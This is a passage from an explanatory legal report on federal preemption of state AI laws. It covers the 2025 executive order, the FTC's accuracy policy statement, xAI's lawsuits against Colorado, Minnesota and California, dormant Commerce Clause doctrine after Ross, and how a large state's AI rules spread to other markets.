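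Judges disagree about this kind of preemption, because it makes them look for purposes that Congress may never have written down. Justice Clarence Thomas rejected it altogether in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

In that case Diana Levine, a musician from Vermont, lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug. A jury found that the manufacturer, Wyeth, should have given a stronger warning. Wyeth replied that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its label. The Supreme Court ruled for Levine because federal rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen the warning before getting the FDA's approval.

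Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court ruled for the manufacturers. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic stomach drug. Federal rules required generic drugs to carry the same label as the brand-name version, so the companies could not add a warning themselves. They could have asked the FDA for help, but the Court held, 5 to 4, that federal law displaces a state requirement if a company cannot meet it on its own without breaking federal law.

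### Which parts of the federal government can preempt

An agency's power to preempt state law depends on the authority Congress has given it. The Supreme Court made this point in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), when it refused to let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) dictate how states calculated depreciation on telephone equipment used for local service.

*Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) is a closer parallel to the dispute over AI. In 2015 the FCC adopted net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It repealed most of them in a 2018 order after deciding that broadband belonged in a category of services it had little power to regulate. In the same order it barred states from passing their own.

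The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, largely upheld the FCC's repeal of its net neutrality rules but threw out the ban on state rules. The FCC had given up its legal authority to regulate broadband providers, so it had no statutory basis for stopping states from regulating them, and a preference for light regulation was not enough.

The court did not rule out that a particular state rule might conflict with federal law. Internet providers made that argument against California's net neutrality law, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit refused to block it.

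An agency's opinion that its rules preempt state law also has limited force. The FDA said in the introduction to a 2006 regulation that its approval of a drug label overrode state-law claims. In *Wyeth*, the Supreme Court gave this statement no weight, partly because the FDA had not let the states comment on it and had reversed its long-held position.

### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11, 2025. In it he complained of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and criticized Colorado's AI Act, which he said might force AI models to give false results.

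The order directs four parts of the government to act, mostly on short deadlines, but does not itself cancel any state law. Only the Justice Department had met its deadline by June 22, 2026, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026).

| Agency | What Trump directed it to do | Progress | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court | Formed on January 9, 2026 | Jung |
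| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws and set conditions on broadband money | Neither published by June 22, 2026 | Jung |
| FCC | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that preempts state laws | Waiting for the Commerce list in June 2026 | Jung |
| FTC | Explain when federal consumer protection law preempts state AI laws | Proposed on July 1, 2026; still a proposal in late November | FTC; Broadband Breakfast |

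The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws. It can argue that federal regulations preempt a state law, that the law interferes with interstate commerce, or that it is unlawful in some other way. The Justice Department set up another AI task force in November 2026, but that one coordinates the department's own criminal and civil enforcement (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

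The FCC would face the same problem as in *Mozilla*. Before it could preempt state disclosure rules, it would have to find a statute that lets it regulate AI developers, but Congress wrote the FCC's main statutes for telephone, broadcasting and cable companies.

### Conditions on federal money

Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws would lose money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which Congress created in 2021 to help states build internet networks. They would lose only "non-deployment funds", the money that doesn't pay for building networks. Trump also told agencies to consider adding a condition to other grants they award at their discretion. A state that had already passed a conflicting AI law might have to sign an agreement not to enforce it while it received the money.

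Congress can attach terms to federal money even where it couldn't impose them directly, within limits the Supreme Court set out in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had withheld 5 percent of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, and South Dakota sued. The Court upheld the condition but explained that such terms must promote the general welfare, be clear enough for states to know what they are accepting, relate to the purpose of the money, and not require a state to violate the Constitution. The financial pressure also can't be so great that states have no real choice.

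Congress crossed that line in the Affordable Care Act, which expanded Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes. States that refused to join the expansion risked losing all their federal Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court compared this threat to "a gun to the head" and barred it.

The broadband condition would probably survive that part of the test, since a state would lose only some of the money from one program. It is more vulnerable to the requirement that conditions be clear, because Congress didn't mention AI laws when it created the program. The link between AI rules and broadband is also weak. Trump seems to have anticipated this objection, since he told the Commerce Department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten the networks the program pays for.

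The most serious problem is that these rules are about what Congress may do, and Congress has not adopted this condition. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that the president could not carry out a 2017 executive order's threat to cut off grants to sanctuary cities on terms Congress had not authorized. The 2025 order is narrower because it limits the broadband condition to what federal law allows, so a court would have to decide how much discretion the broadband statute gives the Commerce Department.

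MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat of a funding cut influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation, even though the Commerce Department had missed its deadline to say which laws counted as onerous. This kind of caution is harder to challenge in court than an actual funding cut.

### The FTC's proposed statement

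The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026).

The FTC's argument has four steps:

1. AI companies tell customers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best and most accurate answers they can.
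2. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal is therefore deceiving its customers.
3. A state law against discriminatory results may push a company to steer its system in this way, and obeying state law is no defense to a charge of deception.
4. Federal law therefore preempts the state law where the two conflict.

As an example of steering, the FTC describes a company that trains its model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts without telling users. The FTC does not treat a model's ordinary factual mistakes as deception.

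In its announcement, the FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI Act as a law that "appears to coerce companies into altering" their models' output. Colorado had already replaced the Act. The FTC acknowledged the change in a footnote but claimed that the new version "poses many of the same concerns", according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site.

The FTC concedes that its statute has no express preemption clause, so its theory depends on a conflict between federal and state law. But it accepts that a company can avoid deception by telling users, prominently and repeatedly, what other goals its system is designed to serve. A company could therefore obey both governments by adjusting its model to comply with Colorado law and disclosing that it had done so. It wouldn't need anyone's permission to post the disclosure, so its position is closer to that of Wyeth, which could change its own label,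 than to that of the generic drug companies.

The remaining argument is that state laws are an obstacle to federal law. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), suggests the FTC might argue that state laws like Colorado's push developers to alter outputs in ways they would struggle to disclose fully. But the firm adds that state rules on transparency, risk management and discrimination can arguably coexist with truthful disclosures.

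Twenty states and the District of Columbia objected in a letter to the FTC, filed by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026). The attorneys general argued that only Congress or the courts can decide that a state law is preempted. They contrasted the FTC Act with the cigarette statute in *Cipollone*, in which Congress had included a preemption clause. They also disputed that an unadjusted model is neutral. Companies already restrict their models' answers about weapons of mass destruction, for example, and the attorneys general did not think this made the models less accurate.

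EPIC made a similar case in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) and added that consumers expect companies to obey the law, so a company that follows a state's discrimination rules isn't misleading anyone. EPIC also argued that biased AI can itself violate Section 5, citing the FTC's case against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain whose facial recognition system the agency found had harmed "especially" Black, Asian, Latino and women customers. A court might conclude that the FTC has changed its position, as the FDA did in *Wyeth*, though the FTC, unlike the FDA, asked for comments.

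In joint comments with two other advocacy groups, EFF (2026) argued that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI answers are accurate enough.

A final policy statement would not settle the matter either, because it would describe how the agency plans to apply the law without creating new law. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The statement's more immediate effect may be on companies, which could face an FTC investigation for doing what a state requires.

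### Colorado's AI Act and the xAI lawsuit

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act on May 17, 2024, while expressing reservations about it. The Act covered "high-risk" AI systems used in important decisions, such as those about loans, jobs, insurance and school admissions. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfavorable treatment or effects based on characteristics such as race or sex. The Act exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

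The legislature later delayed the start date to June 30, 2026. xAI sued on April 9, less than three months before that date. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company claimed that the law:

- violated its right to free speech, by pushing it to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice
- interfered with interstate commerce
- denied it due process
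- violated the Equal Protection Clause, which requires states to treat people equally, because of the exception for diversity.

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. This was its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the department a right to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important to the public, so the judge allowed it to join the same day.

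The department argued that the Act would itself cause discrimination. It said companies would have to monitor their systems' results by race and sex, and the threat of liability would push them to adjust the systems until any differences between groups disappeared. The department also objected to the Act's exception for diversity.

xAI and the department argued that the Act violated the Constitution, not that federal law preempted it, so they didn't need to show that it conflicted with any federal statute.

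All three sides, including Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then asked the court to pause the case, and a magistrate judge agreed on April 27. Under the *Minute Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026), Weiser can't investigate or penalize violations of the law until 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI to block it, and violations before then stay exempt afterward. xAI must file that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final implementing rules.

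On May 9 the Colorado House voted 57 to 6 for the notice-based replacement, SB 26-189. Polis signed it on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

### What the lawsuit achieved without a ruling

Colorado had agreed to the pause, and the magistrate judge cited cost and convenience without deciding whether the Act was constitutional. The order does not require any other state to change its law. Jung nonetheless called the pause the task force's first win and wrote that the court had "fully blocked enforcement".

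The lawsuit probably wasn't the main reason for the rewrite, either. The Miami Herald reported that both the technology industry and groups that wanted AI regulation had criticized the Act. When the Justice Department joined the case, lawmakers were already preparing their third attempt to rewrite it and expected to introduce a bill within days. Weiser therefore gave up little by agreeing not to enforce a law that had not taken effect and might never. Three months later he signed the letter opposing the FTC's statement, so he had not accepted the administration's view of state AI laws.

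The lawsuit may still have added urgency, and it gave companies a pause in enforcement, which the legislature did not. The pause also covers any law that replaced the Act during the 2026 session, including SB 26-189. So when SB 26-189 takes effect in January, Weiser won't be able to enforce it against any company, and no one else has the power to.

Weiser proposed rules for the new law on August 11, according to the law firm Proskauer. The court's docket, last updated on November 16, shows no request from xAI to block the law. The pause could therefore last well into 2027. Each month Colorado takes to finish its rules delays xAI's deadline, and the order does not specify what happens if xAI never files.

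xAI can amend its complaint to attack the new law. Some of its original arguments may no longer apply, since Colorado has removed many of the requirements it objected to.

### Court rulings up to December 2026

By late November 2026 no court had ruled on the FTC's theory, and the task force had not won a ruling invalidating a state AI law. Courts have decided preemption claims under an older federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post and expressly overrides inconsistent state laws.

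In 2025 a federal judge in California held that Section 230 preempted a state law requiring large online platforms to remove or label deceptive AI-generated election content. In Minnesota, Judge Laura Provinzino rejected a similar claim by the social media company X, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. California's law was closer to what Section 230 protects against because it required platforms to act on their users' posts, while Minnesota's makes it a crime to knowingly share certain election deepfakes.

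xAI has also challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to create fake nude images of real people. The legislature passed the ban with only one vote against it. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company in August, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

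Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI emergency relief from Minnesota's AI nudification ban in a July 31 *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) because the company had waited nearly three months to sue. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that the court again refused to block the ban in September. But a federal appeals court temporarily blocked it in early October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law* (2026).

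### The case for leaving preemption to Congress

Some people who want a single national standard also doubt that the executive branch can create one. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the technology think tank TechFreedom, made this argument on the blog of the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group. A lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time, and the challenger has to prove the law unconstitutional, which can take years. In Colorado the Justice Department could join a case that xAI had already started, but Jung expects it to have more difficulty with cases it brings alone.

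EPIC wants the state laws to survive, but it reaches the same conclusion about Congress's role. The two disagree about whether Congress should act. Bills to preempt state AI laws were already before Congress when Jung wrote in June, but he wrote that a patchwork of state rules "seems inevitable" because Congress was gridlocked.

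## How far a state law may reach beyond its borders

The Constitution limits state laws that affect the rest of the country, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. State AI laws usually affect other states because developers sell the same model nationwide.

The main limit comes from the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The clause doesn't mention state laws, but the Supreme Court has long held that it implicitly blocks some of them, a limit lawyers call the dormant Commerce Clause. Before the Constitution, states taxed one another's goods. Rhode Island, for instance, had a special tax on rum from elsewhere in New England.

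### The three tests

**Discrimination.** A state may not favor its own businesses over competitors from other states. In *Baldwin v. Seelig* (1935), New York barred out-of-state dairy farmers from selling milk there for less than the minimum price it guaranteed its own farmers. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the law because it worked like a tariff.

In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that made out-of-state beer companies affirm that they charged no more in Connecticut than in neighboring states. The Court criticized state laws that have the "practical effect" of controlling commerce in other states. Businesses later argued that this wording had created a separate rule, the extraterritoriality doctrine, against state laws with large effects elsewhere.

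Arizona ordered a company to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, which meant building a $200,000 plant it didn't need. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled for the company. Under the resulting test, called Pike balancing, a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

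### California's pork rule

The leading modern case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court considered California's Proposition 12. About 63 percent of the state's voters approved the law in 2018. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs that could not lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around freely, or from the offspring of such pigs.

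The ban applies wherever the farm is, and California imports almost all the pork it eats. Most American pig farms are in other states, such as Iowa, Minnesota and North Carolina.

Two farm industry groups sued, estimating that farmers would have to spend at least $290 million on new pig housing and that farm costs would rise by 9.2 percent, or about $13 a pig. Processors send the cuts from one pig to buyers in many places, so the groups said farmers would have to follow California's rule even for pigs eaten mostly elsewhere. But they conceded that the law treated California farmers the same as out-of-state farmers. The lower courts dismissed the case before trial, so the justices had to decide whether these claims, if true, could amount to a violation.

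All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it controls commerce elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that *Baldwin* and *Healy* were about states protecting local businesses. He added that many state laws, perhaps most, change behavior in other states, as when companies move to avoid a state's income tax.

The justices split over *Pike* balancing. They disagreed about whether judges can weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty, and about whether the pork groups had described a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The Supreme Court's official summary of the case records who took which side:

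| Justices | Can judges weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the groups describe a substantial burden? | Result they favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | California wins |
| Barrett | No | Yes | California wins |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | California wins |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Lower court reconsiders |

Six justices thought judges could weigh the law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and five thought the burden was substantial. The pork groups still lost 5 to 4 because only four justices agreed with them on both points.

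Gorsuch, borrowing a comparison from the late Justice Antonin Scalia, said the task was like deciding whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. On the burden, he pointed out that farmers could give all their pigs more room, separate the pigs meant for California, or stop selling there. If some stopped, other out-of-state farmers could take their place.

Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the groups had described a harm beyond higher costs, since even farmers who didn't want to sell in California would have to comply. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought California's 13 percent share of the pork market was too large for many farmers to give up. He also warned that other states might copy California's approach, for example by banning fruit picked by unauthorized immigrants. Gorsuch answered that if market size mattered, voters in large states would have less power over what their shops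 sell than voters in small ones.

*Pike* balancing survives the decision, so a company can still challenge a neutral law by showing a heavy enough burden. The Court did not decide whether a state may directly regulate dealings that take place wholly outside its borders between people with no connection to it. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), four justices objected to an Illinois law on corporate takeovers because it did this. Gorsuch noted in a footnote that Proposition 12 was different because it covered only pork that companies chose to sell in California.

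### A duty triggered by sales in the state

Suppose a state requires every company that offers an AI model to its residents to publish a report on how it tested the model.

A state AI law would pass the discrimination test if it treated local and out-of-state companies alike. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* concludes that none of the significant state AI laws it considers treats them differently. It would be especially hard to claim that California was protecting local firms at outsiders' expense, since OpenAI and other leading developers are headquartered there.

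After *Ross*, it also wouldn't matter that the company published the same report for customers in Ohio. A *Pike* challenge would probably fail too, because writing a report costs little compared with training a model.

A more expensive duty, such as months of outside testing before release, would be a closer case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett refused to weigh dollars against a moral objection. But a state would probably defend an AI safety law as preventing injuries and financial losses, which are easier to compare with a company's costs. If that satisfied Barrett, there could be five votes for weighing the law's costs and benefits. The company would still have to show that the costs were clearly excessive.

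### A duty triggered by training anywhere

A state law might be written to cover any company that trains a large model anywhere in the world, even if the company never offers the model in the state.

A state can regulate training on its own territory. But if California regulated a company that trained a model in Texas and sold it only to Texans, the case would be close to the situation that the *Ross* footnote set aside. The company also couldn't escape the rule by leaving the California market, which was one of the three choices Gorsuch gave the farmers.

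The Constitution's Due Process and Full Faith and Credit Clauses also stop a state from regulating conduct elsewhere unless that conduct has a "significant contact" with the state, according to the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors.

A state's best argument for regulating developers elsewhere is that a dangerous model could hurt its residents wherever it was trained. In *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), the Supreme Court accepted that a state may prosecute someone for acts in another state that were intended to cause harm within its borders and did. But a developer that has never released its model in the state has probably neither intended nor caused harm there. A legislature can avoid most of the risk that a court will find its law reaches too far by applying the duty only to developers that offer their models to the state's residents.

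### Does one state end up regulating the whole country?

Critics of state AI laws say that even a rule limited to sales in one state changes the product everywhere. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that pork farmers can build new pens to satisfy Californians, but training a second frontier model for one state could cost a billion dollars. Any change a developer makes to its training because of one state's law therefore affects the model everyone else uses.

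*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, by the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, makes a *Pike* argument that the costs state AI bills impose on interstate commerce substantially outweigh the bills' local benefits. Kevin Frazier's *The Obstruction Doctrine* (2026), a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes beyond the existing tests. Frazier argues that more than a century of Supreme Court decisions contain an unnamed principle that some questions are too important for individual states to decide. For this argument to succeed, courts would have to be willing to enforce what he calls "the spirit of the Constitution."

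*Ross* makes all of these arguments harder to win. The pork groups made much the same complaint, which also weakens the contrast between pigs and AI models. They lost even though Kavanaugh agreed that separating pigs by destination would be "practically all but impossible". Gorsuch answered that an industry that needs one national rule can ask Congress for it.

The argument about training also doesn't apply to every AI law. A developer can post a document or add a notice without retraining a model, and if it knows where its users are, it can follow some rules only for those in one state. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether services can reliably determine users' locations.

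Developers would have a better case if two states made contradictory demands about training. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Court struck down an Illinois law requiring a type of mudguard that differed from the one required elsewhere. A trucker might need two to four hours at the border to switch mudguards, and a developer can't switch models that easily. Gorsuch rejected the comparison for pork, writing "Pigs are not trucks or trains", but the Court has not considered whether it applies to AI models. Different reporting rules wouldn't raise this problem, since a developer can usually satisfy all of them at once.

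The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force may bring its own interstate commerce claims, but *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (Harvard Law Review, 2026) calls the executive order that created the task force "at odds" with how the doctrine has evolved.

### California's training data law and the First Amendment

xAI has made a different kind of constitutional argument in California. The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship, so a law that makes a company publish information can violate it.

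California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2024, and the first deadline was January 1, 2026. The summary must address 12 topics, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the approximate number of data points
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
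- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

California's AB 2013 covers free systems and releases going back to January 2022. It has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). The company argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. It also claims that the law is too vague and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property.

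The free speech claim depends heavily on which standard the court uses:

| Standard | What the law must satisfy | Who favors it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and fits that purpose tightly | xAI |
| *Central Hudson* | It directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary | Judge Jesus Bernal |
| *Zauderer* | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome | The state argues for a less demanding test of this kind |

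On March 4, 2026, Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the order at length. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. For example, a customer might want to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data. xAI had argued that California was trying to influence what its models say, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to support that.

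Bernal was tempted to apply the *Zauderer* standard but chose *Central Hudson*, because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertisements. Bernal found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning under *Central Hudson*, but not a likelihood. Further evidence might show that the summaries do little to help consumers or that the law requires more than necessary.

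The vagueness claim also failed. Bernal noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" easily throughout its own complaint. In the order, Bernal also criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief on the state's side, which argues that courts should review laws requiring accurate information about commercial products under a relaxed standard. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by November 28, so Bernal's decision is the latest and the duty to publish remains in force.

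Developers have begun to comply. OpenAI's summary lists broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and information from users, and dates the start of its data collection to around 2018. xAI has posted a similar summary. These general descriptions help California argue that the law doesn't expose trade secrets, but they also help xAI argue that consumers learn little from the summaries, which matters under *Central Hudson*.

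A ruling for xAI could affect other laws too. A state would have more trouble calling a disclosure purely factual if it required developers to publish their own judgments about how dangerous a model is. Congress could not solve that problem by passing a national version, because the First Amendment limits Congress too, although Congress can authorize state laws that would otherwise violate the dormant Commerce Clause.

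## When a large state's rules spread

After *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a state can usually set conditions on what companies sell within its borders, even if those conditions change how the companies work in other states. But a company may be able to follow a state's rule only in that state and keep selling its old product elsewhere. Whether the rule spreads depends mostly on whether this costs the company more than following the rule everywhere, and on whether other legislatures copy the rule.

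### From California to Brussels

David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, coined the term "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. He pointed to cases where rules had moved toward those of the strictest government. Critics of free trade had feared the opposite, a "race to the bottom" in which governments weaken their rules to attract business. In one of Vogel's cases, Congress raised national car emissions standards to California's in 1990, and twelve eastern states later asked to adopt California's newer standards.

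In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford extended the idea to the European Union (EU). Companies that want European customers adjust to EU rules on matters such as chemicals and privacy, and many then follow those rules worldwide, so the EU can influence products elsewhere without a treaty. Bradford wrote in *Exporting Standards* (2014) that work on the California effect had relied on individual examples and had not explained when the effect occurs.

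A state's rule can spread de facto, when companies follow it everywhere although other states do not require it, or de jure, when other legislatures copy it into their own law.

*A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, a paper Josephson wrote for a University of Chicago research fellowship in 2022, describes warning labels as an example of de facto spread. Proposition 65, a 1986 California ballot measure, requires companies to warn Californians about products containing chemicals known to cause cancer or birth defects. A manufacturer can stop selling in California, label only the goods it sends there, or label everything. Adding one machine to the production line to label everything can be cheaper than separating the goods, so people in other states see the warnings too.

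In a recent example of de jure spread, New York amended its frontier AI law in March 2026 to align with California's. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls this the "Sacramento Effect".

De facto spread can also lead to de jure spread. Once a company has paid to meet a strict rule, it may ask its own government to impose the same rule on local rivals that don't sell in the strict market. Siegmann and Anderljung write in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that this kind of lobbying is common with American and Californian rules, but they knew of only one EU rule, an environmental management scheme, for which anyone had demonstrated such lobbying.

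### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that a government's rules spread through the market only if five conditions hold together.

**Market size.** Companies adjust to a rule when access to the market is worth more than the cost of adjusting. An EU directive on scrapped cars limits toxic metals in vehicles and regulates recyclable parts. Korean and Japanese manufacturers, which sell many cars in Europe, adjusted to it. American manufacturers sold almost none there, so the directive had little effect on them. A market's influence on a company therefore depends on its share of that company's sales. California had 39 million people and an economy of $3.6 trillion in early 2022, but a company with few customers there can still leave the state's market rather than comply.

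**Regulatory capacity.** For its rules to spread, a government needs the expertise to write workable ones and the power to punish companies that break them. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. Both companies were American and American authorities had cleared the deal, but the companies couldn't merge in one place and stay separate in another, so the EU's decision ended it worldwide. The EU has no comparable influence over corporate taxes because its member states have kept most of that power.

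**Strict standards.** If a government's rule is weaker than others, companies that already meet the stricter rules have nothing to change. Until the 1980s the United States often had the strictest consumer and environmental rules, and European companies adjusted to them. The EU then tightened its rules while the United States held back, and American companies began adjusting to European rules. The United States is still widely seen as having the strictest standard for corporate governance, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal.

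California often chooses strict rules. Researchers at George Mason University, whom Josephson cites, found that its regulations contained about 22 million words, against an average of around 9 million for all states. Length is a crude measure of strictness, but the researchers also counted more restrictive words, such as "shall" and "must", in California's rules than in any other state's.

Rules spread more easily when they apply to what Bradford calls "inelastic" targets, which cannot move away. European food safety rules work well because shoppers won't leave Europe to avoid them, so a food company has to meet the rules or lose those shoppers. Shipping rules work badly because an owner can register a ship in Liberia or Panama and sail under that country's laws.

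**One condition is that companies cannot easily split the product by market.** The EU's chemical law, REACH, covers every company selling in Europe. Dow Chemical announced that all of its production would comply, wherever it sold the products, and Revlon and L'Oréal reformulated their whole ranges. By contrast, film distributors could use region codes on DVDs to set different prices, release dates and content for each market, so one country's rules didn't have to affect the discs sold in another.

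A product can be hard to split for legal reasons, as with the Honeywell merger, or technical ones, as when Google can't tell for certain which users are European. The reasons can also be economic. American farmers could grow genetically modified crops for buyers at home and other crops for Europe, but they would need separate fields, equipment and storage, so some grow only varieties the EU has approved.

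In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford said that this last condition matters most in the theory. She added that some companies could sell different versions of their products in different markets but don't, because they want one global brand or don't want customers elsewhere to feel less protected than Europeans.

Bradford expected the main check on the EU's influence to come from inside the EU. California also faces an outside check, because Congress can preempt its rules.

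### The company's choice

Siegmann and Anderljung turned the decision whether to split a product into a comparison of profits. A simplified version has two steps:

1. The company stays in the state if its profit there exceeds the cheapest way to comply.
2. If it stays, it applies the rule everywhere when the extra cost of doing so elsewhere is below the cost of keeping two versions.

The extra cost of selling the new version in other states includes any sales lost because customers there dislike it or its price. The cost of keeping two versions includes duplicated development and paperwork, and checking which customers should get which product.

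#### Example: a company faces a strict state rule

In this invented example, a company makes $400 million in profit in a state before the state adopts a strict rule. Complying there would cost $50 million. Extending the rule to its customers in other states would cost $90 million more, while keeping two versions would cost $150 million.

| Option | Cost if two versions cost $150 million | Cost if two versions cost $5 million |
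|---|---|---|
| Leave the state | $400 million in lost profit | $400 million in lost profit |
| Comply in the state only, with two versions | $50 million + $150 million = $200 million | $50 million + $5 million = $55 million |
| Comply everywhere, with one version | $50 million + $90 million = $140 million | $50 million + $90 million = $140 million |
| Cheapest choice | Comply everywhere | Comply in the state only |

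If offering two versions costs $150 million, customers in every state get the product that the strict state requires, but if it costs $5 million, only customers in that state get it, even though the rule and the size of the market are the same.

Suppose the company's profit in the state is only $120 million. If making two versions costs $150 million, the cheapest way to comply costs $140 million, so the company leaves and the rule protects nobody. If making two versions costs $5 million, the company stays and sells a separate version in the state. High costs for separate versions therefore help a large state's rule spread, but they can drive companies out of a small state.

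Customers' preferences can also change the result. If people elsewhere see the compliant product as safer and buy more of it, the extra $90 million could shrink or become a gain. The company might then apply the rule everywhere even though splitting would cost almost nothing.

The model assumes that a product that meets the strictest state's rules also meets every other state's. If two states' rules conflict, the company has to keep two versions or leave one of the states. The model also ignores competitors. Siegmann and Anderljung expect a rule to spread more easily in an industry with a few large companies, because they can all adopt it without losing ground to each other. Google and Facebook, for example, applied an EU code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide.

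### Which AI rules are hard to split

The cost of two versions of an AI system depends largely on how early in development a company has to separate them. Siegmann and Anderljung call this separation a "fork".

A rule about training data can require an early fork, because the developer may have to collect new data and train a second model. One estimate put the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at $4.6 million. Critics of state AI laws now say that a second frontier model could cost a billion dollars. An early fork also affects every product the developer builds on the model.

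A late fork is much cheaper because a developer can adjust a finished model with a small amount of further training, filter its answers or change what users see on the screen. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of Tesla, which used a software update to limit its Autopilot driving system in Europe after the rules there changed in 2018, but left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

Companies can usually follow a state's rules on deployment, meaning how they offer a system to users, by making a separate version for that state late in the process. If a state requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI, a company can estimate users' locations from their internet addresses and show the notice only in that state. The estimates may sometimes be wrong, but the company could accept showing a few unnecessary notices.

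Rules that require human staff are also unlikely to spread, because a developer that has already built a review system for one state still needs more reviewers for each additional group of users. In 2021 Facebook reportedly had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators. In the example above, a staffing rule would raise the $90 million cost of complying elsewhere.

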